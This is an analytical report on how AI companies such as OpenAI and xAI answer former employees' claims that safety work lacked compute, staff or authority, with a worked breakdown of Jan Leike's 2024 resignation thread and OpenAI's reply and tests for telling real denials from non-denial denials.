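# How AI companies answer former employees' claims about safety resources, and how to judge the answers

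## Background: what former employees allege and how companies reply

Frontier AI companies are the few firms building the most capable AI systems. They include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; Google DeepMind; and xAI, Elon Musk's company and the maker of Grok. Some of their employees work on safety, which means testing whether systems are dangerous and looking for ways to make them less so. Since 2024, several people have left these companies and said publicly that safety work there had too few chips or staff, too little time, or too little say over what the company released. The companies often reply, sometimes in a post from the chief executive and sometimes in one sentence to a reporter.

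In this report, an allegation is a statement by a former or current employee that safety resources were smaller, weaker or later than they should have been, or than the company had said. A rebuttal is any public reply by the company or its executives. This definition is broader than the usual one because many of the replies deny nothing.

### Safety resources, and why outsiders rarely see them

Safety resources are the computing power, staff, testing time, money and decision-making authority that a company gives to making its AI systems safe. Computing power, or compute, is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that companies use to train, run and study AI models. Safety researchers need a lot of it. To learn whether a training method makes a model more honest, for example, a team may have to train several versions of the model and run thousands of tests on each. It competes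 for chips with the teams that serve customers and train the next model. Authority matters because even a big, well-equipped team may have little effect on what the company releases if it cannot delay a launch.

Companies publish almost nothing about the resources they give to safety. They do not disclose how they divide their chips among teams, and any safety budget is kept internal. A rare exception is OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 per cent of its compute to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Staff lists are also private, and the size of a safety team tends to come out when the company breaks the team up or moves it. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) put Google's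 AI responsibility team at roughly 90 people.

Former employees saw more than outsiders do, but their figures are hard to check too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. Nolan (2025) repeated the claim some months later in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*. Outsiders can't confirm or correct the figure without a published list showing how many staff there were and who counted as focused on long-term risk.

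Safety resources are hard to count, even for someone with full access to a company's records. A researcher who trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons is doing safety work and also finishing a product. A company that counts that person under safety can honestly report a large effort, while a critic who counts only research on future, more dangerous systems can honestly report a small one.

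### Five kinds of allegation

Most allegations fall under one of five heads, and many leavers make more than one.

- Compute: Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, wrote in May 2024 that it was sometimes "struggling for compute", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).
- Staff and teams: Rosie Campbell, who led policy work at OpenAI, gave the dissolution of the company's AGI Readiness team as one reason for leaving, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*.
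- Testing time: former xAI staff claimed that the company urged engineers to "push to production" at once, sometimes skipping test phases, in the retelling by CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site and a weak source.
- Authority over launches: people inside Google worried in August 2026 that moving the responsibility team closer to the company's lobbyists would cost it independence, as DIGITIMES reported.
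- Culture: David Robinson wrote on leaving OpenAI in October 2026 that its "culture is broken", a phrase relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

Some of these kinds of allegation are easier to settle than others. Chip-hours, headcounts and days of testing are quantities, and the company probably has records of them. Claims about authority can also be checked against who signed off on a launch and whether anyone ever stopped one. Culture has no such record. Two colleagues can sincerely disagree about whether their company's culture is broken, so a company accused of having a broken culture has nothing definite to disprove.

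Exaggeration causes a different problem by making an allegation easier to rebut. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes a former xAI employee who told The Verge, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company." Taken literally, that is false if xAI employs even one person who does safety testing. The speaker presumably meant something less absolute and more damaging, but the company can respond to the literal wording instead.

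### Where companies reply

Executives often reply on social media. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, answered Leike in a joint note on X, and Musk defended xAI there. Such a post puts someone in a position to know the facts on record by name, but nobody can make that person answer follow-up questions.

Reporters more often get a short statement from a spokesperson. When Fortune (2024) covered the departure of OpenAI staff who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broadly human-level ability), a spokesperson replied that OpenAI was "proud of our track record" and described its systems as the safest and most capable. Reporters choose which part of a statement to print, so a vague quotation may come from a fuller answer.

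Some replies begin as internal memos. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to a research executive, and explained why. Wired obtained the memo, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* compared it with the company's earlier reorganisations. Chen was writing for colleagues, who knew far more about the subject than the public did and could object.

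A company blog post has no length limit, so it is fair to notice when it gives no dates or figures. A letter to legislators usually answers written questions, so a reader can compare the two and see which questions the company skipped. Court testimony is the most demanding setting, because the witness speaks under oath and the other side's lawyers may hold relevant documents. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported a suit that could lead to such testimony. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says the company fired him for complaining about the safety of Grok.

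Companies sometimes do not reply. Nolan (2025) reports in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of complaints and insider accounts that two watchdog groups published in June 2025. A news story that merely contains no company reply is weaker evidence of silence. For example, Nolan's January 2025 article on the departure of Steven Adler, an OpenAI safety researcher, quotes no response from OpenAI and does not mention asking for one.

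### What companies say, and Benoit's typology

A company can deny an allegation outright, or it can give a non-denial denial, which sounds like a denial but would still be true if the allegation were true. In claim substitution, the company answers a claim that resembles the one made but differs in quantity, period, recipient or purpose. For example, if a former employee says that one team lacked chips last year and the company replies with its planned safety spending for the next five years, both statements could be true.

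Sometimes a company defends itself by citing safety work, evidence or investigations that outsiders cannot inspect. Microsoft partly did this in 2024 when it answered an engineer who had criticised its image generator. A spokesperson cited "robust internal reporting channels", in a statement quoted in Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content*. Other replies are about the accuser. Responding to departures from xAI, Musk said the company "had to part with some people" to move faster, which addresses why they left but not whether xAI neglected safety.

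When a company loses a safety team or specialist, it often replies that safety is everyone's responsibility. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was spreading the Superalignment team's work across the company. Chen's memo called for safety work "integrated with frontier-model development". After the departure of Chloé Bakalar, by one account OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, a spokesperson said that ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team", according to Female Invest's *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. According to CryptoRank, Musk said that "everyone's job is safety" and cited Tesla and SpaceX as firms that make safe machines without a large separate safety department.

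Finally, a company may concede all or part of the allegation. Employees sometimes concede points that their employer has not. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two senior colleagues publicly agreed with parts of his warning, though one stressed that he was not speaking for the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

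Companies outside AI reply in these ways too. William Benoit, a scholar of public relations, used cases of oil spills, cola advertising and telephone breakdowns to develop a general scheme of how firms answer accusations. *Image repair discourse and crisis communication* (Benoit, 1997) divides an accusation into two parts: someone holds the firm responsible for an act, and an audience the firm cares about finds the act offensive. A firm can address either part, and Benoit identifies five broad strategies for doing so.

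Denial means saying that the act did not happen, that it did no harm, or that somebody else did it. When Pepsi accused Coca-Cola of sparing McDonald's a price rise, Coca-Cola replied that "there were no exceptions". Evasion of responsibility means accepting that the act happened but claiming to be less responsible for it, by pleading provocation, lack of information or control, accident, or good intentions. An AI company would be doing this if it blamed a worldwide chip shortage for a safety team's lack of compute.

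Reducing offensiveness is the broadest category. The firm may praise its own record (Benoit calls this bolstering), play down the damage, distinguish the act from something worse, place it in a broader, more favourable context, attack the accuser, or compensate the victims. Corrective action is a promise to repair the damage or prevent a repeat. Benoit's last strategy, mortification, is to admit fault and ask for forgiveness, as when AT&T's chairman apologised for a breakdown in long-distance service.

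The scheme fits replies about safety resources fairly well, with some overlaps. "Proud of our track record" is bolstering, though it may sound like denial to a quick reader. Claim substitution is close to redefining the attack or drawing attention to other issues, which Benoit lists among the things a firm can do instead of answering the charge. Corrective action does not imply guilt. After an unknown person poisoned Tylenol, a painkiller, its makers introduced tamper-resistant packaging while correctly denying that they had caused the resulting deaths. Similarly, an AI company that announces a new safety team after a resignation has not thereby admitted that the old one was too small.

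Benoit was advising firms on how to recover their reputations, and for that purpose, he writes, "perceptions are more important than reality". Someone judging an allegation cares more about reality. The typology classifies true and false denials together, so identifying a company's strategy doesn't show whether its denial is true. Benoit says firms at fault should probably admit it at once, but he also notes that an apology may invite lawsuits. A company worried about lawsuits may therefore avoid admitting even a small failing, so the lack of an admission is weak evidence either way.

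### The main exchanges, 2024 to 2026

| Date | Company | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft | Engineer Shane Jones writes to a US regulator about Copilot Designer; Microsoft cites its internal channels | Thurrott |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Jan Leike says his team struggled for compute; Altman and Brockman reply on X | Axios |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | Safety staff depart; a spokesperson expresses pride in the company's record | Fortune |
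| October 2024 | OpenAI | Miles Brundage resigns, and the AGI Readiness team he led comes to an end | The Next Web |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Watchdog groups publish *The OpenAI Files*; OpenAI does not respond to Fortune | Nolan |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI dissolves its mission alignment team; the team's leader says its research was "wrapping up" | Tech Brew |
| February 2026 | xAI | Former staff say the company has no safety work; Musk says safety is everyone's job | The Decoder, CryptoRank |
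| June 2026 | xAI | Devin Kim sues, saying xAI fired him for raising safety concerns | Bloomberg |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Safety teams move under a research executive; Mark Chen explains the change in a memo | The Next Web |
| August 2026 | Google | News of the responsibility team's move to global affairs prompts internal concern | DIGITIMES |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Jacob Coxon resigns; two senior colleagues agree with parts of his warning | Nolan |
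| October 2026 | OpenAI | David Robinson resigns; OpenAI says it continues to improve its safety measures | Bot Mutiny |

### A record mostly about OpenAI

OpenAI accounts for more than half of these rows. Nolan wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had "largely avoided these rebukes" before Coxon left, with most of the public criticism going to OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, was among the earlier exceptions. He left Anthropic in February 2026 with a letter, quoted by Tech Brew, about constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", but that phrase doesn't refer to a resource the company could give figures for. The xAI allegations are blunter and come largely from anonymous sources, with Kim the exception.

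The count partly reflects how much each company has made public, so it is not a reliable ranking. OpenAI promised a specific amount of compute, which critics could measure it against, and set up several named safety teams, whose closure reporters could cover. A company that never promised a figure or named a team would give critics and reporters far less to point to, however little it spent on safety.

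No case has turned up in which a former Google DeepMind employee said safety work lacked resources and the company replied. The closest is the dispute over the responsibility team, but that concern came from inside the company. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala) reports that two DeepMind safety researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, left in 2026 with public warnings, but these were about the pace and danger of AI development across the industry. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) says that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned over military contracts.

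Shane Jones made a related complaint about Microsoft while he still worked there. He wanted Copilot Designer, which makes images from written prompts, taken off the market until it had better safeguards. According to AIWI, a whistleblower group, Jones went to senators and regulators only after Microsoft and OpenAI had failed to respond to him. Microsoft did reply to his safety allegation, but his complaint was not mainly about the staff or compute behind the safeguards.

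A search found nothing comparable for Meta, though it was not exhaustive. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) describes researchers changing employers, and a Meta spokesperson commented on which of them had belonged to the core team.

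## Split the allegation and the reply into separate claims

A resignation post usually mixes facts, complaints and predictions. If the company answers only the predictions, someone reading quickly may think it has answered everything. So the first step in judging a reply is to break the post and the reply into separate claims and match them up.

US federal courts similarly require claimants to use numbered paragraphs, each limited where practicable to "a single set of circumstances", under the rule printed in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010). The other side must then admit or deny the allegations, and a denial must respond to their substance, under the next rules in *Rule 7. Pleadings Allowed; Form of Motions and Other Papers*. Researchers who build software to detect evasive politicians also start by splitting questions. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a research competition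 using US presidential interviews from 2006 to 2023, where the organisers split each multi-part question into single questions before anyone judges the answers.

A chief executive does not have to answer a former colleague's posts on X, so not answering a claim there does not mean admitting it. Jan Leike's exchange with OpenAI in May 2024 is a good example to practise on because both sides' statements are short and public.

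### Leike's nine claims

Leike explained his resignation in a thread on Friday 17 May, the day after he left. *OpenAI*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reprints it in full. In much of the thread, Leike thanks colleagues, lists his team's achievements and gives the general view that building smarter-than-human machines is dangerous. The rest contains nine claims about OpenAI.

The claims are of four kinds. A checkable fact is a claim that records could show to be true or false. A comparison ranks one thing against another, so settling it takes evidence about both. A forecast is about what will happen, and a value judgement is about what should happen.

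1. Leike had been "disagreeing with OpenAI leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time" (checkable fact).
2. "Much more of our bandwidth" should go on getting ready for the next generations of models (value judgement).
3. Leike was "concerned we aren't on a trajectory" to get the problems involved right (forecast).
4. Over the past few months, his team was sometimes "struggling for compute" (checkable fact).
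5. It was getting "harder and harder" for the team to do its research (comparison with earlier months).
6. Over the past years, safety processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (comparison).
7. Safety culture had done the same (comparison).
8. OpenAI was "long overdue in getting incredibly serious about the implications of AGI" (value judgement).
9. OpenAI "must become a safety-first AGI company" (value judgement).

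Leike put culture and processes in one sentence, but they need separate entries because only the processes leave a record that OpenAI could produce. Some of the value judgements also imply factual claims. For example, someone who says OpenAI must become a safety-first company presumably thinks it is not one yet.

Leike's claim about bandwidth covers more than his own team. He named eight areas, including security, monitoring and societal impact. Axios summarised the thread more narrowly, as a complaint about underinvestment in the team's work. OpenAI could have given the Superalignment team all the chips it wanted and still neglected the other areas.

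### The two replies

Altman replied first, in a few lines. He praised Leike's contributions to alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) and to OpenAI's safety culture. He wrote that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do" and that "we are committed to doing it", and promised a longer post within a couple of days. These statements contain one value judgement and two promises. The longer post followed the next day.

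Leike thought OpenAI was putting too little of its effort into preparing for future models. "A lot more to do" is a weaker claim than any in his thread, because it could also be true of a company that had already put in plenty of effort.

The longer statement came on Saturday 18 May. Brockman, in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, posted it over both men's names. It is under 500 words long and makes these main claims:

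- OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks and opportunities of AGI, called early for international governance and helped pioneer ways of assessing AI systems for catastrophic risks (checkable facts).
- It had been laying the foundations for safe deployment, for example through its work on GPT-4 before release and on abuse monitoring afterwards (checkable facts, though without figures).
- The future would be "harder than the past" (forecast), so OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work (value judgement). It had adopted its Preparedness Framework, a set of procedures for handling catastrophic risks, the year before (checkable fact).
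- It would be possible to deliver much more capable systems safely, after "an enormous amount of foundational work" (forecast).
- OpenAI did not yet know when it would reach its safety bar for releases, and "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines" (a statement of policy).
- It would "keep doing safety research targeting different timescales" (promise).
- "Empirical understanding" could help to show the way forward (value judgement about method).

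The word "keep" appears twice in that list, and each time it implies a further claim. A company can keep elevating safety work only if it has already elevated it. Altman and Brockman gave no evidence that resources had risen, and Leike's account of his own team suggests the opposite. A claim implied by a single word like this deserves its own entry.

### The claims side by side

In the table below, "answered" means that Altman or Brockman took a position on the claim and gave a reason or example, whether or not they were right. "Partly answered" means that they addressed the subject but missed the period, the comparison or the detail. "Partly answered" combines several labels from the competition on politicians' answers, including "general" and "deflection". *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) defines a "general" answer as one that lacks the requested specificity, and a "deflection" as one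 that starts on topic and then makes a different point. The competition has no label for agreeing with a critic, so the table also uses "conceded" for those replies.

| Leike's claim | Kind | Closest words in the replies | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Long disagreement over priorities | Fact | An outline of "our overall strategy", with no mention of a dispute | Partly answered |
| 2. Much more effort should go on preparation | Value judgement | Leike is "right we have a lot more to do" | Conceded in part |
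| 3. Not on a trajectory to solve the problems | Forecast | "It'll be possible to deliver them safely" | Partly answered: possible is not the same as on course |
| 4. Team struggled for compute | Fact | None | Unanswered |
| 5. Research got harder to do | Comparison | None about the past; a promise to "keep doing safety research" | Unanswered |
| 6. Safety processes took a backseat | Comparison | The Preparedness Framework; the work on GPT-4 | Partly answered: no comparison with products |
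| 7. Safety culture took a backseat | Comparison | "It's ok if that pushes out release timelines" | Partly answered: about future releases, not past years |
| 8. Long overdue in getting serious about AGI | Value judgement | Early calls for governance; work on assessing catastrophic risks | Answered |
| 9. Must become safety-first | Value judgement | "Harmony of safety and capabilities" | Partly answered: harmony puts neither first |

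Some of these marks are debatable. A more generous reader could give the claim about processes a full "answered", since the Preparedness Framework is a published document. A stricter reader might say that calling for governance doesn't prove the company is serious internally. The two "unanswered" marks are harder to dispute.

Both of those claims concern Leike's own team in the months before he left. Neither reply contains the word "compute" or mentions chips, budgets or the Superalignment team. Yet the claim about compute was probably the easiest of the nine to settle. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter. Kahn's sources also said that leaders had turned down the team's requests for chips. Altman and Brockman could have given the team's allocation for each of the last few quarters, or just said that the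 team had received what it asked for.

There are several possible reasons why they didn't. Leike may have been right. OpenAI may treat the division of its chips as a trade secret, or its leaders may not have wanted to argue publicly about numbers with a respected colleague who was leaving. We can't tell which from the exchange alone. A reporter would be wrong to write either that OpenAI had denied leaving its safety team short of compute or that it had admitted doing so.

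Critics were harsher about the statement. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, a forum post that tracked events day by day, concluded that it "doesn't really say anything", and Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* called it "a bit long-winded and vague". The blogger thezvi asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which points in the statement were new, and by the end of the conversation none was left. But newness is the wrong test for a rebuttal. If OpenAI had published its chip allocations in 2023, repeating them in 2024 would still have answered Leike.

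The statement also contained more than these critics acknowledged. Axios read the line about release timelines as a reply to the charge of rushing out products. Neowin and Kahn read the closing remarks as a preference for testing real models over working out in advance how to control hypothetical ones. If that reading is right, Altman and Brockman were giving their side of the disagreement over priorities, though readers have to infer this from "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward".

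### Leike's claims by the same standard

None of Leike's nine claims includes a figure. He describes periods of time as "quite some time", "the past few months" and "the past years". He doesn't name a launch that went ahead too early or anyone who refused his team anything. As thezvi points out, he never mentions Altman in the thread.

The compute claim is checkable, but the word "sometimes" makes it almost impossible to refute. A single week short of compute would make it true, so OpenAI would have had to show that the team never ran short. The word also makes the claim mild, since most research teams at AI companies probably struggle for compute sometimes. If Leike had written that leaders refused most of his team's requests between December and April, OpenAI could have checked its records and contradicted him, and readers could have learned more from its failure to do so.

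Leike gave no measure for "harder and harder" and no example of safety losing out to a product. OpenAI could argue against his value judgements but could not disprove them. Its reply was therefore vague partly because the thread contained few specifics to address.

Former employees may have good reasons to hold back. Kahn reported that OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back vested equity (shares already earned) from people who criticised it, although Altman said it had never done so. A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found the letter's charges thin and offered confidentiality agreements as one possible explanation. Such agreements are a reason not to hold vagueness against Leike, but they don't make his claims any easier to test.

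### The company's best case

Altman and Brockman wrote that, given the questions Leike's departure had raised, they wanted "to explain a bit about how we think about our overall strategy". Most of Leike's thread was about priorities and direction, and they replied at that level. They never said they were answering him point by point, so it would be unfair to judge their statement as a failed attempt to do so.

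This defence works for the compute claim, which is a detail of one team's budget, but less well for strategy. Timothy Lee, a commentator who said he was not worried about existential risk from AI, wanted to know whether Altman thought the Superalignment team had taken the wrong approach or had been badly managed, and whether its resources would go to a new effort. The statement leaves these strategic questions open. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee later that month, but the committee's job was to make recommendations.

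Altman had also raised expectations for the longer post. He promised it in the same message in which he said Leike was right, and Newsday reported that it would be "on the subject". It was therefore reasonable to look in the post for something about compute.

### Rules for splitting

Limiting each claim to one subject, one quantity and one period prevents false contradictions as well as false answers. In August 2024 John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left for Anthropic and wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support for alignment research, because company leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". Silicon Republic's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival Anthropic* (2024) quotes the note. Schulman and Leike could both be right, although their accounts seem to conflict. Schulman was describing investment in alignment research generally and gave no dates, while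 Leike was describing one team's access to chips in the months before May. Schulman's note counts against a broad claim that OpenAI's leaders did not care about alignment, but it is much weaker evidence against the narrow claim about compute.

It is best to keep the original wording, because paraphrases change claims. A photo caption in Newsday reports Leike as saying that "product safety" took a backseat, but he wrote about safety culture and processes. The summary at the top of thezvi's post attributes to him the claim that OpenAI broke its public commitments on compute, but his thread mentions no commitment. Others made that accusation, so OpenAI can't have dodged it in a reply to him. Paraphrases also change the replies. Neowin's opening paragraph turns "harmony of safety and capabilities" into "a harmony of safety capabilities", which removes the tension that Leike was complaining about.

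The people involved were in a position to know different things. Leike co-led the Superalignment team, so he is a strong witness on whether it ran short of compute and a weaker one on what other teams received. Altman and Brockman could have found out both. According to Futurism, Schulman was already leading alignment work on products like ChatGPT before May and took over the top safety post after Leike left. He could speak at first hand about support for his own work, but may have known less about the Superalignment team's chips that spring. Nobody had inside knowledge of whether OpenAI was on course to control systems that did not yet exist, so Leike's forecast and the company's are only as credible as the reasons given for them, and neither side gave many.

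## Tell a denial from a statement that only sounds like one

Altman and Brockman's omission of compute is easy to see once the claims are side by side. A reply that stays on the subject and sounds confident but contradicts nothing is harder to notice. Journalists call such a reply a non-denial denial and usually trace the term to The Washington Post's reporting on Watergate, the scandal that ended Richard Nixon's presidency in 1974. In *All the President's Men*, the 1976 film about that reporting, the paper's editor, Ben Bradlee, uses the term for White House statements that insult the reporters without saying the story is inaccurate.

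### The test

To test a reply, a reader can assume the allegation is true and check whether that makes any sentence of the reply false. If it does, the company has denied the allegation; otherwise it hasn't, however indignant the reply sounds.

Suppose a former employee says that a company cut the testing of a new model from eight weeks to two. "We take testing extremely seriously" could still be true if the employee is right, because people can take something seriously and still rush it. "We tested the model thoroughly" could probably be true too, since the company decides what counts as thorough. "Testing lasted seven weeks" cannot be true if the employee is right, so it is a denial. "That is false" is also a denial, even though it gives no details. This test shows only whether the company has denied the claim, since a denial can be a lie.

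Readers have to test an answer against one claim at a time. When Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, he denied that the company had punished its critics this way, but not that the exit agreements allowed it to. The threat of losing equity might be enough to keep a former employee quiet.

A statement can also sound like a denial when it changes the tense of the claim. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) begins with a television interview from January 1998, in which Jim Lehrer asked President Bill Clinton about Monica Lewinsky: "You had no sexual relationship with this young woman?" Clinton replied that "there is not a sexual relationship". Investigators later found that there had been one, which had ended months before the interview. Clinton's answer was true of the present, but many viewers wrongly took it to cover the past. Companies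 make the same switch, perhaps without meaning to, when a former employee describes last year and a spokesperson describes what the company is doing now.

### Why listeners hear a denial

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners come to believe things that a speaker never said. *The Artful Dodger*, by Rogers and Norton, summarises his account. People assume that a speaker is cooperating, so they expect the right amount of information and expect it to be true, clear and relevant. If a remark seems to fall short of one of these expectations, they look for an interpretation that meets it. In Grice's best-known example, a reference for a philosophy job mentions only the candidate's good English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the candidate is bad at philosophy, although the referee never wrote that.

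Something similar happens when one paragraph of a news story reports that half of a company's safety staff have left, and the next quotes a spokesperson who is proud of the company's safety. The quotation seems relevant only if the company thinks the criticism is unfair, so readers assume that it does. They can then easily assume that the company also disputes the number.

Grice also observed that a speaker can cancel an inference of this kind without self-contradiction. A quicker version of the test is therefore to add the allegation to the end of the reply and check whether the result contradicts itself. "Testing lasted seven weeks, and we cut it to two" does, so the reply is a denial. A company would be embarrassed to say "We take testing extremely seriously, and we cut it from eight weeks to two", but the two claims are consistent.

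Rogers and Norton ran four experiments, published in 2011, on how often people notice that an answer doesn't fit the question. In the first, 333 people recruited online watched a four-minute clip of a mock political debate. One speaker gave the same answer about universal health care in every version, but some viewers heard him asked about health care and others about illegal drug use. Afterwards, the viewers tried to pick the question he had been asked from a list of four. When the answer fitted the question, 85 per cent picked correctly. When it didn't, 45 per cent did, and 40 per cent thought the question had been about health care.

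The mismatch was obvious to people who read the answer, as 94 per cent of a separate group of 48 matched it to health care. Whether viewers remembered the real question depended on what they were paying attention to. Among those who saw the dodge, 39 per cent of people given no special instructions remembered the question. Only 25 per cent did so when told to think about whether they liked the speakers, which is what guessing would produce, compared with 69 per cent when told to check whether the speakers were answering.

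The second experiment used audio and 243 listeners, and added a question about the War on Terror. That topic was so far from health care that more people noticed the dodge. In the third, listeners thought better of a speaker who fluently answered a similar question than of one who stumbled through an answer to the question asked. In the fourth, keeping the question visible during the answer helped people spot the dodge.

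These people were following live speech, whereas someone with a news story can reread it. But news stories rarely print the question the reporter sent to the company, so readers can't compare the answer with it. The closest substitute is the original wording of the allegation, which readers can copy out above the company's reply.

### Misleading with true statements

Clinton's answer is an example of paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Rogers and colleagues distinguish it from two other kinds of deception using the example of a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate, Claire. If Claire says there must be plenty of others and the recruiter keeps quiet, that is a lie by omission. If the recruiter claims to have three other equally suitable candidates, that is a lie by commission. A recruiter who palters truthfully tells Claire that more than 100 people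 applied and ten had interviews, which leads her to believe she has serious rivals.

The research consisted of two pilot studies and six experiments, with more than 1,750 participants by Time's count. The researchers surveyed experienced negotiators on an executive course at Harvard Business School, and 52 per cent admitted to paltering, the Los Angeles Times (2016) reported. In the negotiation experiments, people who paltered did about as well as people who lied outright, and found their conduct easier to justify. The people they had misled judged paltering about as harshly as lying once they learned the facts, and thought it worse when it answered a direct question than when the palterer volunteered the statement.

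These figures need some caution because one of the paltering paper's five authors, Francesca Gino, lost her tenure at Harvard in 2025 after the university found that she had committed research misconduct in other work. She denies the misconduct. In the Many Co-Authors project, Gino's co-authors record whether she was involved in collecting the data for their papers, among other things, and the entry for the paltering paper is *Living #49*. But the distinction between the three kinds of deception doesn't depend on any data, and Gino was not an author of the paper on dodged questions.

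Paltering is a serious accusation because a palterer "knowingly leads the listener to a false conclusion", as Todd Rogers put it in the Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014). If the former employee's allegation is false, a reply that leads readers to think so hasn't misled them. And a spokesperson who sends out a standard paragraph without knowing the staffing figures isn't knowingly misleading anyone. An outsider can often show that a reply denies nothing, but can rarely show that it is a palter.

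The research also suggests a better way to ask for comment. Rogers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive. Buyers who asked no direct questions never heard about the fault. People are generally far more likely to reveal such things when asked directly, though some lie instead. A reporter who asks a company whether it would like to comment invites a general statement. It is harder to answer "Is the figure wrong, and if so, what is the right one?" with a general statement, and if the company does so, the reporter can tell readers.

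### "Proud of our track record"

Kokotajlo claimed that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his figures, which were that about 30 people had been working on these issues and about 16 remained. The article names ten people who had left, including Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had led the Superalignment team with him. That is fewer than the drop of about 14, and it isn't clear that Kokotajlo counted all ten. He had left in April 2024, four months before the interview, and still had friends doing this work at the company.

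OpenAI's spokesperson told Fortune that the company was proud of its record, had the safest and most capable systems, and believed in its scientific approach to risk. The spokesperson also agreed that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial, and said that OpenAI would keep engaging with governments and civil society.

If 14 of the 30 had left, OpenAI could still be proud of its record, believe in its approach and keep talking to governments. Its products could even be the safest on the market, since the people who left had mainly been concerned with controlling future systems. Every sentence in the statement could still be true, so the statement does not deny Kokotajlo's figure.

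Kokotajlo also complained of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. The line about rigorous debate comes closest to answering this, but it isn't a denial either, because a company can consider public debate crucial while discouraging its own researchers from taking part.

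That line makes more sense in context. Kokotajlo was one of 13 people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of 4 June 2024. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept staff from voicing their concerns, and asked AI companies to tolerate criticism. An OpenAI spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, told The New York Times that the company was proud of its track record, believed in its scientific approach and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The remark about debate was at least relevant to the signatories' request to be free to criticise, but it did not deny that the agreements existed.

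Twelve weeks later, OpenAI gave Fortune almost the same statement in response to Kokotajlo's headcount. OpenAI can't have written that wording with his figure in mind, because it had already used it. The lack of a denial is therefore weaker evidence that he was right than it would be in a statement written in response to his figure.

Nobody from OpenAI disputes the figure in Goldman's article, and a search found no later challenge. A tight deadline only partly explains this. Fortune published the story on the afternoon of 26 August, and the article still includes a line saying that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. But Fortune added OpenAI's statement the next day, after the company had been able to read the figure in print.

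OpenAI could reasonably have replied that Kokotajlo was counting too narrowly, or said how many people it had hired since. Some of the remaining Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work, and other employees worked on the safety of current models. Kokotajlo admitted that he could not speak for everyone who had resigned, and Schulman, one of the eight, had said publicly that he was not leaving for lack of support. The figure remains one informed person's estimate. A reporter could fairly write that OpenAI did not dispute it, but not that OpenAI confirmed or denied it.

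### Robinson's resignation and Pusateri's reply

David Robinson's resignation in October 2026 drew a more detailed reply, and the test gives a more mixed result. Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led transparency work on the safety team and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He explained why he left in an Atlantic essay on 3 October. The headlines focused on his verdict that OpenAI's "culture is broken", which he repeated on NPR a week later, according to Simon (2026) in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

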